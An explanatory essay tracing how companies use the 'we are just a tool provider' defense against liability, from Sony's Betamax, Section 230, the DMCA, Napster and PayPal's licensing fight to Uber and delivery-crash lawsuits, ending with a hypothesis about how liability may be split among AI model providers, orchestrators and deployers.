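# How "we are just a tool provider" defenses to liability change as industries mature, from online hosts and PayPal to AI agents

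## What the tool-provider defense claims and what it tries to avoid

The tool-provider defense is the claim that a company only supplies technology and so is not responsible for what others do with it. Intermediaries, companies that connect other people who post, pay, drive or sell, make the claim most often. Online hosts, PayPal, Uber and Amazon have all relied on some version of it, and the companies behind AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools and accounts) now have reason to try it. The defense matters because the law usually attaches duties to a line of business. For example, a taxi firm has to carry a passenger with a guide dog, but a firm that only writes software for drivers may have no duty to that passenger.

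In September 2025 the US Department of Justice sued Uber under the Americans with Disabilities Act, alleging that drivers turned away passengers with service animals or folding wheelchairs and that Uber charged some passengers improper fees. Uber asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the Act's transport rules cover only companies "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people", whereas Uber is "a technology company that develops and operates smartphone apps". It also argued that the drivers had refused the rides, and that nothing in the complaint showed they were acting as Uber's employees or legal agents (people authorized to act on its behalf). Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in her *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026). At that stage a judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations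 as true, so her ruling only let the suit go ahead.

The "technology company" argument is a coverage denial, a claim that a law does not apply to the company at all. It is very useful when it works, because a company that wins on coverage has no duties under the law and never has to explain what happened on a particular ride. Uber and its rival Lyft have repeatedly lost this argument under the Act's transport rules. In 2021 a federal judge in California wrote that if Uber is a technology company, so is Yellow Cab, which dispatches its taxis by radio. The US Department of Justice's *United States’ Opposition to Uber’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) quotes that line.

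Other companies have won with much the same argument. Expedia and Priceline defeated hotel-tax claims because they did not operate the rooms they sold. Turo, an app for renting other people's cars, avoided liability under a California car-rental statute because it neither owned nor controlled the cars. Judge Kim distinguished these cases because they involved different statutes and businesses. Even under the disability law, the ride-hailing companies have won at least once on one provision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), one court held that a "place of public accommodation" must be an actual physical place, and that drivers' cars do not qualify. Whether a company can successfully deny that a law covers it therefore depends on the wording of the particular statute, and often on how much the company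 controls.

Uber's argument about its drivers belongs to an allocation dispute, in which the parties accept that some rule applies and argue over which of them pays, though Uber accepted this only for the sake of argument. A lawsuit over Amazon's delivery business is a purer example, because the dispute was entirely about who was responsible for an accident and did not depend on an unusual reading of a statute. In 2024 the driver of an Amazon-branded van crossed the center line of a New Hampshire road and hit a car driven by Malcolm Carnwath, who lost a leg and suffered a brain injury. The driver worked for a contractor, and for most of the lawsuit Amazon denied that it was responsible for him. It accepted liability a week before trial, and a Massachusetts jury awarded Carnwath $56 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026).

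Companies often blend the two arguments. In a document that The Inquirer (2023) obtained, the food-delivery company DoorDash described one of its drivers as having worked "using a technology platform maintained by DoorDash" and as "a bona fide independent contractor". The platform phrase can support a coverage denial, while the contractor phrase shifts the cost to the driver.

### Who pays when a delivery injures a bystander

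Suppose a customer orders dinner through an app, and the app company offers the delivery to a courier who drives his own car. On the way, the courier looks down at a message from the app and hits a pedestrian who has never used it. The pedestrian loses $40,000 in medical bills and wages, and the courier can pay $10,000.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The courier is clearly liable for negligence, but the pedestrian can collect only what he has. To hold the company liable for negligence too, she must show that the company itself was careless. In a 1993 case against Domino's, a federal court in Indiana found enough evidence of this to put before a jury. The company's founder had written in a newsletter that every pizza should be "a matter of life and death", even though franchisees had told Domino's that its 30-minute delivery guarantee was a safety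 hazard and the company knew that insurers agreed.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else, such as an employee or a legal agent. If a courier employed by the company drives carelessly on the job, the company is liable however careful it was itself. But a business is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, and whether someone is a contractor depends largely on how much the company controls the work. Companies therefore write "independent contractor" into their agreements, and injured people look for evidence of control. In *Joseph v Blake* (2025), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, kept Uber in a crash case partly because the driver had testified that he just followed whatever Uber told him.

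An accident similar to the invented one happened in Raleigh, North Carolina, in October 2021, when a DoorDash driver struck and killed Benjamin DeRose as he crossed a street. The driver settled for $50,000. The plaintiffs then sued DoorDash, and the court dismissed every claim against it in *DeRose v. DoorDash, Inc*, published by FindLaw. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the driver was an independent contractor, so they could not rely on ordinary vicarious liability. They argued instead that DoorDash was itself negligent, pointing to the word "dash" in its name and its emphasis on speed. The court answered that an estimated arrival time is not a guarantee, that nobody had warned DoorDash of a danger, and that the driver had kept to the speed limit. Negligence claims survived against the owners of the corner property, whose trees and shrubs had allegedly blocked the view.

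A Georgia jury went the other way in 2024, after an Amazon contractor's van ran over a child. Jurors put 85% of the fault on Amazon for negligent training and 10% on the driver (Crisco, 2024). They also found that Amazon controlled the contractor closely enough to owe the driver's share as his employer, which brought Amazon's part of the $16.2 million verdict to about $15.4 million.

Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. The DeRose plaintiffs also tried this, arguing that app-based delivery is "ultrahazardous", but failed because North Carolina puts only blasting in that category. Strict liability has a much larger role in product liability, the law that holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. For a defective design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which brings the test close to negligence.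 A pedestrian can use product liability by arguing that the app itself is defective, as Theresa Brookes did after a Lyft driver hit her in a crosswalk in Florida. In 2022 a judge let her claim proceed, reasoning that Lyft had designed the app in a way that promoted distracted driving and could control the risk to pedestrians. This account comes from her own lawyers, in RDCY's *Landmark Order Issued in Lyft Litigation*, and the order was a pretrial ruling that did not find the app defective.

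A company that defends itself by saying it only supplies a tool raises the product liability question of whether that tool was safe. A driver's status as a contractor does not answer that question.

| Rule | What the pedestrian must show | Who bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, courier only | The courier drove carelessly | Courier $10,000, pedestrian $30,000 |
| Negligence, courier and company | The company was careless too; the jury splits fault equally and each owes only its share | Company $20,000, courier $10,000, pedestrian $10,000 |
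| Vicarious liability | The courier drove carelessly as the company's employee or legal agent | Company $40,000 |
| Strict liability | The company's activity caused the harm and falls in a strict category | Company $40,000 |
| Product liability | A defect in the app caused the harm | Company $40,000, less any share the jury gives the courier |

The same facts can make a company liable under one rule but not another. In February 2026, an Arizona jury found Uber liable for $8.5 million to a passenger who said her driver had raped her. The jurors found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent, roughly someone the company lets customers believe works for it, but rejected claims that Uber was negligent or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026). Legislatures can also override all of these rules. A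 2020 Florida law gives ride-hailing companies that meet its conditions a general "no liability" rule, which an appeals court interpreted as extending well beyond vicarious liability, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Court Says 2020 Law Gives ‘Very Broad’ Liability Immunity* (2026).

### The economic case for and against charging the intermediary

Economists start from the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which is usually the wrongdoer. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) points out that it costs a malicious user nothing to refrain from posting a fake sex video, while a platform must pay to find and remove it. Ideally, the wrongdoer alone would pay for the harm. But many wrongdoers are anonymous, abroad or broke, and someone who will never pay has little reason to take care. Holding a better-placed third party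 liable is a much older practice than the internet. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman, 2004) notes that courts sometimes hold a bar liable when a customer it served drives home drunk and hurts someone, or a car owner liable for harm caused by a person who borrowed the car.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the app has 1,000 couriers who together hit ten pedestrians a year, at a cost of $40,000 per accident. Any one of three precautions would prevent eight of those accidents.

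| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Each courier pulls over to read messages ($300 in lost time) | $300,000 | $80,000 | $380,000 |
| The company locks the screen while the car moves | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Pedestrians take longer routes | $600,000 | $80,000 | $680,000 |

The company is the least-cost avoider. A courier who had to pay for accidents in full would expect to owe $400 a year, or $80 if he pulled over, so pulling over would be worth its $300 cost. But he can pay only $10,000 per accident, which lowers his expected bill to $100, or $20 if he pulls over. Because pulling over would save him only $80, he keeps driving. Pedestrians bear the unpaid losses, which total $300,000 a year across all couriers. If the law makes the company pay that unpaid part, the screen lock costs it $100,000 and saves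 it $240,000, so the company installs it.

The argument against holding intermediaries liable starts from the risk that they may protect themselves in ways that cost society more than the harm they prevent. Suppose the screen lock is unavailable, and the company can prevent the same eight accidents only by dropping the 100 couriers its software rates as riskiest. The company gives up $1,000 in commission on each courier, $100,000 in all, to save $240,000, so it drops them. But each courier's work is also worth, say, $5,000 a year to him and his customers, and the company doesn't bear that loss. Including the lost commission, society gives up $600,000 to prevent $320,000 of harm, and at least 92 of the 100 couriers would not have hit anyone.

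Hamdani made this argument about internet service providers in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*. He wrote that their incentives differ from their users', so full liability would lead them to censor too much. A negligence rule reduces the problem because a court can decide that dropping 100 couriers is more than reasonable care requires, but only if it can estimate figures like these. Fear of overblocking is also one reason for Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online hosts from most liability for what users post.

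Spier and Van Loo accept that liability can chill useful activity but think lawmakers have overrated the danger. Automated monitoring has made prevention cheaper, and platforms often earn money from the users who do harm. They think the case for liability is strongest when the victim is a bystander. Customers who fear injury can leave or pay more for safety, which gives a platform some reason to protect them. This resembles a well-known argument against product liability by the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, which platforms have cited in court. The pedestrian in the example is not a customer and can do neither, so the market argument has very little force for her, even if it holds for customers.

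### The AI chain and the two-stage claim

An AI agent adds parties to the chain. The model provider trains an AI model and offers access to it. The orchestrator is the company whose software turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. One company may fill two of these roles or all three. In the delivery example, a restaurant might use an agent to manage its couriers, and the agent might be what messages the driver at the junction:

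> model provider (trains the model) → orchestrator (connects it to maps and messaging) → deployer (the restaurant) → courier → pedestrian

Each company can make a version of the tool-provider defense. The model provider sold a general-purpose model, the orchestrator sold software that the restaurant configured, and the restaurant bought a product whose workings it could not inspect. These defenses have some basis, since knowledge really is scattered along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may never hear of defects found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for the one that puts the system to use.

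The two-stage claim is a hypothesis that the defense changes as an industry matures. In the early years, companies argue that existing rules don't cover them because they are not banks, taxi firms, sellers or publishers. Some do this as part of a deliberate strategy that legal scholars call regulatory entrepreneurship, which means building a business whose success depends on changing the law. Later, once courts reject the argument or legislatures write rules for the new industry, companies accept that some rule applies and argue over which party in the chain is liable. If the same happens with AI, model providers, orchestrators and deployers will stop disputing whether existing law covers them and start disputing each other's share of liability.

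Uber made both the coverage and allocation arguments in its 2026 motion, eleven years after courts began rejecting its coverage denial, so the stages can overlap. The claim must therefore be about which argument decides cases and sets costs in a given period. Evidence against it would include an industry whose companies kept winning on coverage, as Expedia and Turo did under their statutes, or one that fought over allocation from the start.

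## 1984–2008: Online hosts and file-sharing services seek protection

The tool-provider defense won a major victory in 1984, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* Universal and Disney had sued in 1976 over Sony's Betamax recorder, which let people tape television programs at home. The studios argued that owners who taped their films were infringing copyright, and that Sony was responsible because it had marketed the machine. They sought money and an injunction to stop Sony from making and selling Betamaxes. They sought nothing from the people doing the taping, and the one owner they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm.

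Sony won five to four. The Copyright Act did not expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company is liable if it knowingly sells a part made specially for infringing a patent, but not if it sells a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Stevens applied the same rule to copying equipment, protecting its sellers as long as the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

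The Betamax met this test in two ways. First, some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, told the trial court that they did not mind home taping. Rogers, who made the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, thought that recording it was a real service to families. Second, the majority found that even when owners objected, recording a program to watch it once at a more convenient time was fair use, which the law allows without permission. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of Betamax owners recorded for this purpose half or most of the time.

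Stevens also worried that a win for Universal and Disney, which together supplied well under 10% of television programming, would give them a say over whether anyone could buy a video recorder. He thought Congress should make such decisions. His concern is close to the overblocking argument, because Sony's surest way to avoid liability would have been to withdraw the product, hurting everyone who used it lawfully.

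*Sony* is the clearest example of the defense because the company had so little connection to the harm. Its only contact with users came "at the moment of sale". It could not see what they taped, and it could not stop one of them without taking the machine away from all of them. Stevens contrasted this with earlier cases in which the defendant had kept some control. Courts had held dance halls liable when the bands they hired played unlicensed music, but not landlords who rented out a building for a fixed sum and took no part in what happened inside. An online host falls somewhere between the dance hall and the landlord. It keeps running the service after a customer signs up, it can delete what the customer posts, and victims can phone it to complain.

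### Hosts as newsstands or newspapers

Online services first needed the defense against libel claims. A newspaper or anyone else who repeats a libel is normally as liable as the person who first published it. Courts treat bookstores, libraries and newsstands more leniently, as distributors who are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the statement. The Supreme Court gave this idea constitutional support in 1959, when it struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they knew nothing of the contents. The court reasoned that if booksellers could safely sell only what they had inspected, their shelves might be nearly empty.

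In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the online service CompuServe asked the Southern District of New York to apply the newsstand rule. One of its more than 150 forums carried *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which allegedly called a competing newsletter a "new start-up scam". The competitor sued. An independent company managed the forum under a contract with CompuServe and had a separate contract with *Rumorville*'s publisher, who accepted total responsibility for the contents and uploaded each issue before CompuServe could see it. The court concluded that CompuServe had no more editorial control than a library or a newsstand. The plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the statements, so CompuServe won without a trial. This was a limited coverage denial, because CompuServe escaped the rule for publishers but remained subject to libel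 law.

Prodigy, a competing service owned by IBM and Sears, made the same argument four years later and lost. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud". Prodigy had promoted itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court agreed that courts should generally treat bulletin boards like bookstores, but he held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had made it a publisher.

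Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. It also relied on its contract with the Board Leader for Money Talk, which stated that he was not its legal agent and required him to cover its losses. Ain called this "talismanic language" and looked instead at how closely Prodigy directed the Board Leader's work, as courts would later do with delivery and ride-hailing drivers.

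Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere, but together they gave hosts a reason to stop moderating what their users posted. CompuServe avoided liability because it left the content alone, while Prodigy lost because it had tried to remove the worst of it. Ain thought people exaggerated the danger that hosts would stop moderating, since customers who wanted a family service could pay enough to cover its extra legal risk. He also noted that Congress was considering a bill that might override his ruling.

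### Section 230 and the *Zeran* decision

The parties settled in October 1995, apparently before Ain had ruled on Prodigy's request to reconsider, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007). In February 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which included Section 230, whose stated aim was to overturn the Prodigy result.

Section 230 has two key provisions. Under the first, no provider of an interactive computer service can "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a host for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material it considers objectionable. A host could now moderate as much or as little as it liked. Congress made exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, among others, so Section 230 did not protect hosts against copyright claims.

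Neither provision dealt expressly with a host that knows a post is false and leaves it up. A hoax raised that question. On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board. The post listed "Ken" as the contact and gave the number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who ran his business from home and could not change his phone number. Zeran called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post. More posts followed, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and for failing to screen out new ones. He never sued the person who wrote them, and said that AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person.

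In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 mentions only publishers and speakers. He considered AOL a distributor, like a newsstand, which can be liable if it keeps selling a publication it knows is libelous. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. He wrote that libel law treats a distributor as a type of publisher, with a lighter standard of fault. He added that a host that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is what publishers do.

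Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. If a complaint could make a host liable, the host would have to quickly investigate each one and make a legal judgment. It would face liability only for keeping posts up, not for taking them down, so it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. The Prodigy problem would also return, because a host that screened its own boards would find more bad posts and risk more claims.

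*Zeran* therefore went further than undoing *Stratton Oakmont*. Under the newsstand rule, AOL would have had to answer Zeran's claim because he had told it about the posts, but after the decision it did not have to. Later courts almost universally followed *Zeran*, according to Seltzer's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough*, a set of course readings on internet law. In England, by contrast, the Defamation Act 1996 offered a defense only to those who took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were helping to publish a libel. In *Godfrey v Demon*, a High Court case, an internet provider left a post up after the plaintiff asked it to remove it. He claimed damages only for the period after Demon knew about the post, when that defense was weakest.

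On Zeran's account of the facts, AOL was probably the least-cost avoider among those the law could reach. Nobody knew who the hoaxer was, but AOL could delete a post in moments once Zeran had called. Like the pedestrian in the delivery example, Zeran could not protect himself by switching to another service. Wilkinson's answer depended on the total burden of complaints. He may have been right, but he decided the case on the pleadings, before the parties had produced evidence of how many complaints AOL received or what handling them would cost.

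### Protection with conditions: copyright and the EU rule

Copyright owners got a different arrangement. In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gave hosts a safe harbor, which protects them from liability only if they meet stated conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. Hosts have no duty to monitor for infringement, but they must cooperate when an owner complains.

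Section 512 of the copyright law, *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, sets out the procedure. For example, a mother uploads a video of a school play in which a pop song is playing, and the record label finds it.

1. **Policy.** Before any complaint arrives, the host must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers and must have told its users about it.
2. **Notice.** The label sends the host a signed notice that identifies the song and the location of the video. It has to state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and make a declaration under penalty of perjury.
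3. **Removal.** The host must "expeditiously" remove the video or block access to it, and tell the mother that it has done so.
4. **Counter-notice.** If she thinks this is a mistake, she can say so in a sworn statement and consent to the jurisdiction of a court. The host forwards her statement to the label.
5. **Restoration.** The host puts the video back within 10 to 14 business days, unless the label sues.
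6. **Termination.** If she turns out to be a repeat infringer, the host has to apply its policy and close her account.

A host that follows these steps does not have to decide who is right and can leave the label and the uploader to settle the matter in court. However, Wilkinson's objection to notice liability applies here too. Removing the video is the host's safest response to any notice, and a mother who is in the right may not want to swear a statement and risk a federal lawsuit over a school play. Congress tried to limit abuse by forbidding knowingly false claims.

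Copyright owners have the opposite complaint. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that courts have interpreted the duty to cut off repeat infringers so loosely that owners don't get their side of the bargain. Record companies later sued the internet provider Cox over customers it had kept connected despite repeated infringement notices, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

The European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, *Directive 2000/31/EC*, applied a similar bargain to illegal content in general, including libel. Under Article 14, a host is not liable for what a user stores if it doesn't know the material is illegal, or if it removes the material expeditiously once it finds out. A host also loses protection from damages claims if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Member states may not impose a general duty to monitor, as Barata notes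 in *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*. The directive did not include a counter-notice procedure like the American one.

These rules differ most when a host receives an accurate complaint and ignores it.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect of ignoring an accurate complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Newsstand rule, as in *Cubby* | Libel in the US before Section 230 | The host can be liable, because it now knows |
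| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Most claims over what users post | The host is still immune |
| DMCA section 512 | Copyright | The host loses the safe harbor, but the owner still has to prove a case against it |
| EU Article 14 | Illegal content of any kind | The host loses its protection, and national law determines whether it is liable |

### Napster, Grokster and Roommates.com

File-sharing companies tested how far *Sony* extended. Napster gave away software that let people copy music files from one another's hard drives. The songs never passed through Napster's computers, but its servers kept an index of which users had which songs. Record companies won a preliminary injunction in 2000, and Napster appealed, arguing that its users were sampling music before buying it or accessing recordings they already owned. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit refused to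 treat this as fair use. Napster users made their files available to strangers, whereas people who taped programs on a Betamax kept the tapes at home.

The court applied two tests. Under contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe, an online service is liable if it knows of specific infringing material on its system and materially contributes to the infringement. A general awareness that some users infringe is not enough. Under vicarious liability, which in copyright does not require an employee or legal agent, a service is liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and benefits from it financially, even if it does not know of the infringement. Napster's index and its power to block users set it apart from Sony on both tests. The injunction effectively shut down Napster's business, and it settled for about $26 million and declared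 bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. Brand owners later raised a similar question about how specific eBay's knowledge of counterfeits had to be.

The next file-sharing companies, Grokster and StreamCast, did not keep an index as Napster had. Their users searched one another's computers, so the companies could argue, as Sony had, that they distributed a product and did not control how people used it. The lower courts agreed, and were the first to accept the *Sony* defense from file-sharing companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

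The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Justice David Souter wrote that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, if clear statements or other active steps show that purpose. The defendants, Grokster and StreamCast, had both courted former Napster users. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, they had also made no effort to develop tools to control infringement, and they sold advertising, so heavy copying increased their revenue.

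*Grokster* did not overturn *Sony*. Souter made clear that a distributor is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe, or because it provides ordinary technical support and updates. Law Journal Newsletters' *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) explains that he took the new inducement rule from the same section of patent law that had supplied Stevens with the staple article rule. Sony would have passed the new test too, because the trial court had found no evidence that its advertising encouraged any of the recordings the witnesses described. After 2005, a company relying on *Sony* had to worry about its internal emails and marketing plans as well as its product.

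Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing, lost part of its Section 230 immunity because it had helped produce the content at issue. To sign up, users had to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children living with them. Fair housing groups sued, and the court compared the questions to ones a real estate broker could not lawfully ask a client in person, as the ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* reports.

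Section 230 protects a host only from liability for information supplied by another "information content provider," which Congress defined to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski concluded that a site can host one part of a page and co-author another. Under his test, a site loses immunity for content if it contributes materially to the content's "alleged unlawfulness" (quoted in an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2008). Roommates.com lost immunity for the questions it required users to answer and the profiles it built from their answers, but kept it for a comment box in which users could write whatever they liked.

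Losing the immunity did not decide the case. One of the dissenting judges complained that the majority wrote as if it had found discrimination, when nobody had yet litigated the issue. When the Ninth Circuit reached that question in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012), it decided that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to choosing a roommate. The site won because the Act did not cover what its users were doing, after its claim to be just a host had not been enough.

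### Why hosts won a statute early, and what people make of it

Congress passed Section 230 less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. Payment, ride-hailing and marketplace companies did not get a comparable national law. One reason is that Congress was already working on the Communications Decency Act when Ain ruled, so hosts could add their protection to that bill. Their request also suited lawmakers, who wanted the Act to keep indecent material away from children, because Prodigy, which had just lost in court, advertised itself to families. Hosts could also draw on the free speech cases that protected booksellers, which don't help a bank or a taxi firm.

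The most important reason may be that hosts had no organized opponent. Banks and taxi companies hold licenses and have reason to object when a newcomer avoids the rules they follow, but future libel victims are scattered, and few know they will need a remedy. The copyright law is a useful comparison because it dealt with many of the same companies two years later. Movie studios and record labels were organized, and the safe harbor that hosts received came with many conditions. The comparison is imperfect because a label can identify its own song much more reliably than a host can tell whether an accusation is true.

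This history fits the two-stage claim only in part. *Sony* was already about whether a manufacturer should be liable for its customers' copying, which is closer to an allocation dispute than to a coverage denial. Hosts then argued over coverage in the libel cases, and Congress settled the argument in their favor with Section 230. Their share of liability for libel was then zero, so they had little reason to negotiate over it. Congress gave them less protection in copyright, where they were soon arguing about who had to do what after a notice of infringement.

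*Section 230* (2025), by the digital rights nonprofit EFF, defends the law on the principle that people are responsible for their own actions and statements. On this view, Congress had to protect the services that carry speech, from email to Reddit, so that people without much money or technical skill could reach an audience.

Some critics fault the courts. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute and its history when he found a broad free speech purpose in a law designed to encourage screening. This criticism is only partly fair. Congress did write that it wanted to remove disincentives to filtering, but in the same section it also praised the internet as a forum for political discourse and promised to keep its market free of regulation. The critics have a stronger case about notice, which the text of Section 230 does not mention.

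Others want Congress to change the law. Senator Mark Warner's office published a marked-up version of Section 230 that would remove protection for content that a host is paid to carry and require hosts to prove that they qualify for immunity. Plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing hosts over the design of their products.

In 1997, Wilkinson predicted that notices would create an "impossible burden." Hosts have handled copyright notices since 1998, and services built on user uploads have grown enormously in that time, so notice liability is workable for at least some kinds of harm. It is less clear whether it would work for libel, because a host would often have to decide who was telling the truth.

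## 1999–2005: PayPal says it is not a bank and becomes a licensed money transmitter

PayPal, which had no equivalent of Section 230, launched in October 1999 with a way to send money by email. By January 2001, officials in four states had told it that it was, or might be, running an unlicensed bank. The fullest account of the dispute is in PayPal's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report for 2001, filed a month after the company went public. The report gives PayPal's side, but its admissions deserve some trust because a newly listed company that hides a legal threat risks shareholder lawsuits.

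To pay someone, a customer entered an email address and an amount. PayPal took the money from the customer's credit card, bank account or PayPal balance and added it to the recipient's balance. The recipient could withdraw the money, spend it or leave it there. By the end of 2001 PayPal had 12.8 million accounts, and about two thirds of the $3.5 billion it handled that year paid for online auctions. PayPal described its network as building on existing bank accounts and credit cards. In effect, its tool-provider defense was that it only moved payments and left banking to the banks.

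### Money transmitter licenses

Two kinds of state law could apply to PayPal. Banking law governs companies that take deposits, which they owe to their customers and can usually lend to others. Money transmitter law governs companies that move money from one person to another without being banks, such as Western Union. More than 40 states had money transmitter laws or similar ones, and had passed most of them before anyone did business online.

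PayPal believed that these laws covered it in only a few states. Starting in May 2000, it contacted regulators or applied for a license in the 36 jurisdictions where it was least sure whether it needed one. Nine told it in writing that it needed no license, eight never replied and one was still considering the question in March 2002. The nine letters show that PayPal had a serious argument that the laws did not cover it, although the regulators relied on PayPal's own description of its service.

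PayPal applied for licenses in 18 jurisdictions. By March 2002 it held three, from Oregon, West Virginia and Maryland. It had filed 13 of the other 15 applications only that month, more than two years after it began serving customers. The company warned investors that states could fine it for the time it had operated without a license, and that a 2001 money-laundering law could add federal penalties.

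The licenses were not especially demanding. A licensed company had to file reports, submit to examinations, keep customers' money in safe investments and maintain a minimum bond or level of capital, which PayPal put at no more than $2 million in total. But even that was a problem for a startup. In American Banker's *PayPal Veterans Share State Licensing War Stories*, PayPal's general counsel, John Muller, said that investors had bought preferred stock, which looked like debt on the company's books and gave it a negative net worth of several million dollars. When PayPal went public in February 2002, that stock converted to common stock and the company's net worth turned positive. This probably explains some of the rush of license applications in March. By arguing that it needed few licenses, PayPal had gained time to grow until it could qualify for them.

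### The money left on account

The banking question was more dangerous because PayPal could not easily have met a bank's requirements. In July 2000 the New York State Banking Department wrote that PayPal was doing "illegal banking" by keeping payments on account for future use, and that it should not offer this option to New Yorkers. Louisiana's regulator reached the same view in August, adding that this "is not an acceptable activity". Officials in California and Idaho raised the question but did not decide it.

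The states objected to PayPal holding balances for its users. If PayPal took money from a sender and passed it straight to a recipient's bank, it was a transmitter. But if the recipient could leave $100 with PayPal for months and withdraw it at any time, PayPal owed him that $100, much as a bank owes its depositors.

PayPal responded by changing who owned the money. From November 2000, American customers could have their balances moved automatically into a money market fund, a low-risk investment fund with returns close to short-term interest rates. Customers owned the fund's shares directly, so PayPal did not owe them that money. In August 2001, PayPal changed its user agreement for customers who had not chosen the fund. It would now act as their legal agent and place their money in accounts at outside banks, and it could not lend the money or use it for its own business.

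However, PayPal kept the interest it earned on customer balances. A company that simply owes a customer $100 can keep whatever it earns on the money until it pays, but if it holds the $100 as the customer's legal agent, the money and normally the interest belong to the customer. Customers can agree to let an agent keep the interest as a fee, so keeping it did not disprove PayPal's claim to be an agent, but it made PayPal look more like a borrower. The interest came to $2 million in 2000, or 14% of PayPal's revenue, and $3.8 million in 2001, or 4%.

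The annual report also describes a practice that is hard to reconcile with the new agreement. Wells Fargo, which handled PayPal's bank transfers, required PayPal to keep at least $11 million on account. PayPal used customers' money to meet this requirement until December 2001, four months after the change.

New York repeated its objection in January 2001 and February 2002. On February 7, 2002, a week before the share sale, Louisiana ordered PayPal to stop transmitting money for its residents until the banking question was settled. Six days later, Louisiana's staff said the service could continue for the time being. Eric Jackson, PayPal's first marketing director, told American Banker that calls to the state from hundreds of angry users had probably helped. Louisiana residents sent less than 1% of PayPal's payments by value, but New Yorkers sent 6.4%, so losing New York would have hurt PayPal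 more.

### What the FDIC decided

In September 2001 PayPal asked the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, whether that insurance would cover the customer money PayPal had placed in banks. It also asked the FDIC to confirm that PayPal was not taking deposits under federal law, hoping the answer would influence the states. The FDIC's lawyers replied on February 15, 2002.

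The lawyers agreed that if one of the banks failed, insurance could pass through PayPal and cover each customer up to $100,000. PayPal had to label the accounts as held for its customers, keep records of each customer's share, follow the FDIC's recordkeeping rules and actually act as an agent. (Poor records left many customers unable to reach their money when Synapse, a company that linked payment apps to banks, collapsed in 2024.) The lawyers thought that parts of the user agreement strongly supported PayPal's claim to be an agent, but that keeping the interest might be inconsistent with it. In March PayPal moved the money into accounts that paid no interest, giving up the income to protect its legal position.

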